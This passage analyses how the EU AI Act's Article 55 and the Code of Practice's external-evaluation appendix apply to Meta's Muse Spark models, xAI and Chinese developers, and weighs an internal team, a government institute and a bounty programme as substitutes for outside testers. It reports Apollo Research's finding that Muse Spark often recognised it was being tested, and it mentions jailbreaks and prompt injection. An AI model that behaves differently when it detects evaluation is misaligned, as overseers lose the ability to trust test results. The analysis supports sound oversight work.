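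| Model | Release | Systemic-risk model? | When Article 55 applies in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Presumed, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | By 2 August 2027 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | Doubtful, at roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | By 2 August 2027, if it qualifies and Meta had placed it on the EU market before August 2025 |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Probable, because of its capabilities | From its first day on the EU market |
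| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | Probable, with stronger hacking skills | From its first day on the EU market |

Meta may therefore need an explanation now for the Muse models. The later deadline for older models covers their whole lifecycle, including updates, but Meta could hardly present Muse Spark as an update of Llama 4, since it says it rebuilt its AI stack "from the ground up". Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version of the model that reasons longer, using several agents at once. Meta concluded that this version stayed within the same risk thresholds as the original.

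### What Meta says about outside testers

Meta assesses its models under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. Meta rates a model "high risk" if its capabilities could substantially contribute to a catastrophic outcome, and releases such a model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta has promised to explain in its reports "where our evaluations fell short".

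Outsiders contributed to the assessment of Muse Spark. Apollo Research found that the model often recognised it was being tested, at the highest rate Apollo had observed. An external human red team found a few working jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), and Meta fixed most of them in Meta AI before launch. Meta's staff also used tests that outsiders had built, such as PropensityBench, which UMIACS's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New Multimodal AI Model* (2026) describes as a framework led by the University of Maryland.

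Both sides of the argument about outside testing can use Apollo's finding. An outsider reported a problem that affects how far anyone can trust the test results. But Meta's follow-up found evidence that awareness of being tested had changed the model's behaviour in only 3 of 20 evaluations. Those three were mostly external evaluations with publicly available materials, and none related to dangerous capabilities or the launch decision. In Meta's own tests for dangerous capabilities, the model almost never mentioned being tested. Meta could argue that its private tests were more reliable than outside tests that the model might have seen before, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

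Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) states that consultants with decades of experience in biodefence supported the assessment of biological and chemical risks. Its two sections on third-party red teaming cover FORTRESS, a set of dangerous requests, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. FORTRESS comes from Scale AI, in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025. The Code's definition of "independent external" excludes anyone who depends financially on the provider or its associates, so the AI Office would have reason to ask how independent the FORTRESS testing was.

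Version 1.1 also shows what would change if Meta signed the Code. It solved 92.9% of the hacking challenges in CyBench, compared with 65.4% for the first version, and Meta could no longer rule out "high risk" in cybersecurity before safeguards. Under the Code, Meta could not have called the new version "similarly safe or safer" for cyber risks and would have needed outside evaluators for them. Jailbreak and prompt-injection tests would not have been enough, because they mainly measure how well the safeguards work, not what the model could do without them.

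Meta's framework also omits harmful manipulation and radiological and nuclear weapons, which the Code covers. These gaps matter regardless of who does the testing. Meta may have good reasons for them, such as judging that its models add little to these risks, but it would have to state those reasons in a gap analysis.

### xAI and the Chinese developers

xAI is in nearly the opposite position. It signed only the Safety and Security Chapter and said that the Code's copyright provisions went too far. Under the guidelines, a company that opts out of a chapter loses the Code's help in showing compliance on that subject, but for safety xAI can point to the Chapter, provided it does what the Chapter says.

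That includes Appendix 3.5. But the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index found outside testing at Meta, which had not committed to it, and no evidence of it at xAI, which may have relied on one of the two exceptions. Signing the Code is therefore a poor guide to whether a company uses outside testers, and the AI Office has reason to question both companies, though about different things.

No Chinese developer appeared on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025, so DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were also outside the Code. Whether they had to demonstrate anything under Article 55(2) depends on the model. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters in use per token. The Commission's formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, although later models may well exceed it.

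These companies publish the weights of many of their models, but that doesn't exempt them. The Act relieves open-source providers of some documentation duties only if their models pose no systemic risk. Open weights make independent testing much easier, since any laboratory can download the model and remove its safeguards. But outsiders get this access only after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw copies already downloaded.

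A European company could also become a non-signatory provider by accident. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a systemic-risk model substantially enough becomes the provider of the modified model and takes on the duties in Article 55. The usual test is whether the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than an ordinary business could use to adapt a model to its own documents.

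### A gap analysis for Appendix 3.5

Suppose a company that has not signed the Code plans to release a model in the EU that is much better than its predecessor at both biology and hacking. The Code's exception for similarly safe models would not apply, and the company does not want to hire outside evaluators. It is considering three substitutes:

- A walled-off internal team of 15 employees who had no part in building the model or its safeguards. The board appoints the team's head and fixes its budget for three years, nobody's pay depends on the release, and the AI Office receives the team's conclusions unedited.
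- A government institute that tests the model at public expense for three weeks before release, including a version without safeguards.
- A published bounty programme that pays up to €50,000 to anyone who gets dangerous help from the model. It opens to invited testers before release and then to the public, and the company publishes its rules and the number of valid reports.

Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) give the points of comparison, which are independence, skill, access to the model, and coverage of each systemic risk.

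#### The walled-off team

Employees cannot be independent in the Code's sense, because they depend on the company for their salaries. Separating an internal evaluation team from the rest of the company removes some of the pressure to reach a convenient conclusion, but the team may still share the company's assumptions about what counts as a dangerous result.

The other three points are easier for the company. Employees can meet any of the Code's examples of suitable qualifications, which are a PhD or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. The team can have complete access to the model for months, whereas outside testers often get a week or two. If the company recruits widely enough, the team can cover every systemic risk except where the relevant knowledge is secret.

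The company can also test whether the separation between its evaluation team and its developers works. It could secretly train a copy of an earlier model to help with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, and see whether the team notices. It could also give the team an old model in which outsiders had found a serious fault. If the team found both problems, that would be much better evidence than an organisation chart.

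#### The government institute

An institute that takes no money or instructions from the company is probably independent in the Code's sense. If so, its work is independent external evaluation, and the company has done part of what Appendix 3.5 describes without signing the Code. An institute could still be too friendly to a company that its government wants to promote, and the Commission may be less willing to rely on an institute from outside the EU.

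The institute may be more skilled than any evaluator the company could hire. UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, argues that state-backed evaluators can use their unique expertise to assess national security risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Meta belongs, agrees that outside assessment may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where companies may lack the data or expertise.

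The main weakness is coverage, because the institute chooses which models and risks to test. The British one has concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art. The institute might test for biological and hacking risks but not manipulation, or it might have no staff free before the release date. If it classifies its findings, the company may be unable to show them to the AI Office.

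#### The bounty programme

Bounty hunters earn money by finding faults, so they have a better incentive than evaluators who hope for a further contract. However, the company decides which reports are valid and what it pays for them. The hunters' skill is unpredictable, and most can neither tell whether a biological recipe would work nor lawfully test it. They normally see only the finished product with its safeguards on.

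The programme can therefore show that someone got past the safeguards, but little about what the model could do without them. A month with no valid reports might mean the safeguards are strong or the prize was too small. The Code mentions bounty programmes as one way to monitor a model after release and, in Appendix 4.5, as a check on the security of a company's networks. It does not treat them as a substitute for the outside evaluations in Appendix 3.5.

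| | Independence | Skill | Access | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walled-off team | Partial | Strong, except on secret subjects | Very strong | All risks, if staffed for them |
| Government institute | Strong | Very strong on security risks | Depends on the company | Only the risks it chooses |
| Bounty programme | Mixed | Unpredictable | Weak | Mainly safeguards |

### What the company could defend

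If recital 114 lets the provider choose the tester, the walled-off team is enough, provided its tests are good. The company would not have to separate the team from the rest of its staff, though doing so would help show that the evaluation was sound. Testing by the institute alone would be enough only for the risks it covered. A bounty programme alone would not be enough, because Article 55(1)(a) requires a proper evaluation regardless of who carries it out.

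If the Commission may review the choice, the answer depends on the risk. The company could probably defend relying on its internal team for hacking, where it can hire excellent staff and measure the results. This would be harder to defend for nuclear weapons or advanced biology, where the important knowledge may lie outside the company, though the institute could supply much of it. The strongest combination would use the internal team for every risk, add the institute for those two, and keep the bounty programme as a continuing check on the safeguards.

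If the Act expects both kinds of testing wherever suitable, the company cannot rely on its internal team alone unless it shows that outside testing was unsuitable or unavailable. The obvious evidence would be a record of whom it asked, when, and why they refused. The institute's testing satisfies this reading for the risks it covers, but the company would need to justify the lack of outside testing for each of the others.

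| Substitute | Free choice | Reviewable choice | Both where suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walled-off team alone | Defensible | Defensible where its skills are sufficient | Weak without evidence that outside testing was unsuitable |
| Institute alone | Only for the risks it tests | Only for the risks it tests | Incomplete, because internal testing is missing |
| Bounty programme alone | Not defensible | Not defensible | Not defensible |
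| Team and institute together | Defensible | Strong | Strong for the risks the institute tests |

The AI Office's October 2026 statement is the biggest challenge to relying on an internal team, because it linked outside evaluators to the Article 55(1)(b) duty to assess risk. A company that relies on its own staff should therefore explain why its conclusions about risk are trustworthy, as well as why its tests were good. The results of the hidden-fault exercise would help, as would a case in which the team delayed a release against the product division's wishes.

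Whatever combination it chooses, the company should state what its substitute cannot do. Signatories that can't find an evaluator have to allow for the extra uncertainty. A non-signatory could allow for it in biology by withholding the model's most capable version from the public until the institute has tested it. That would be a stronger answer to the Commission than claiming that its internal team had left no gap.
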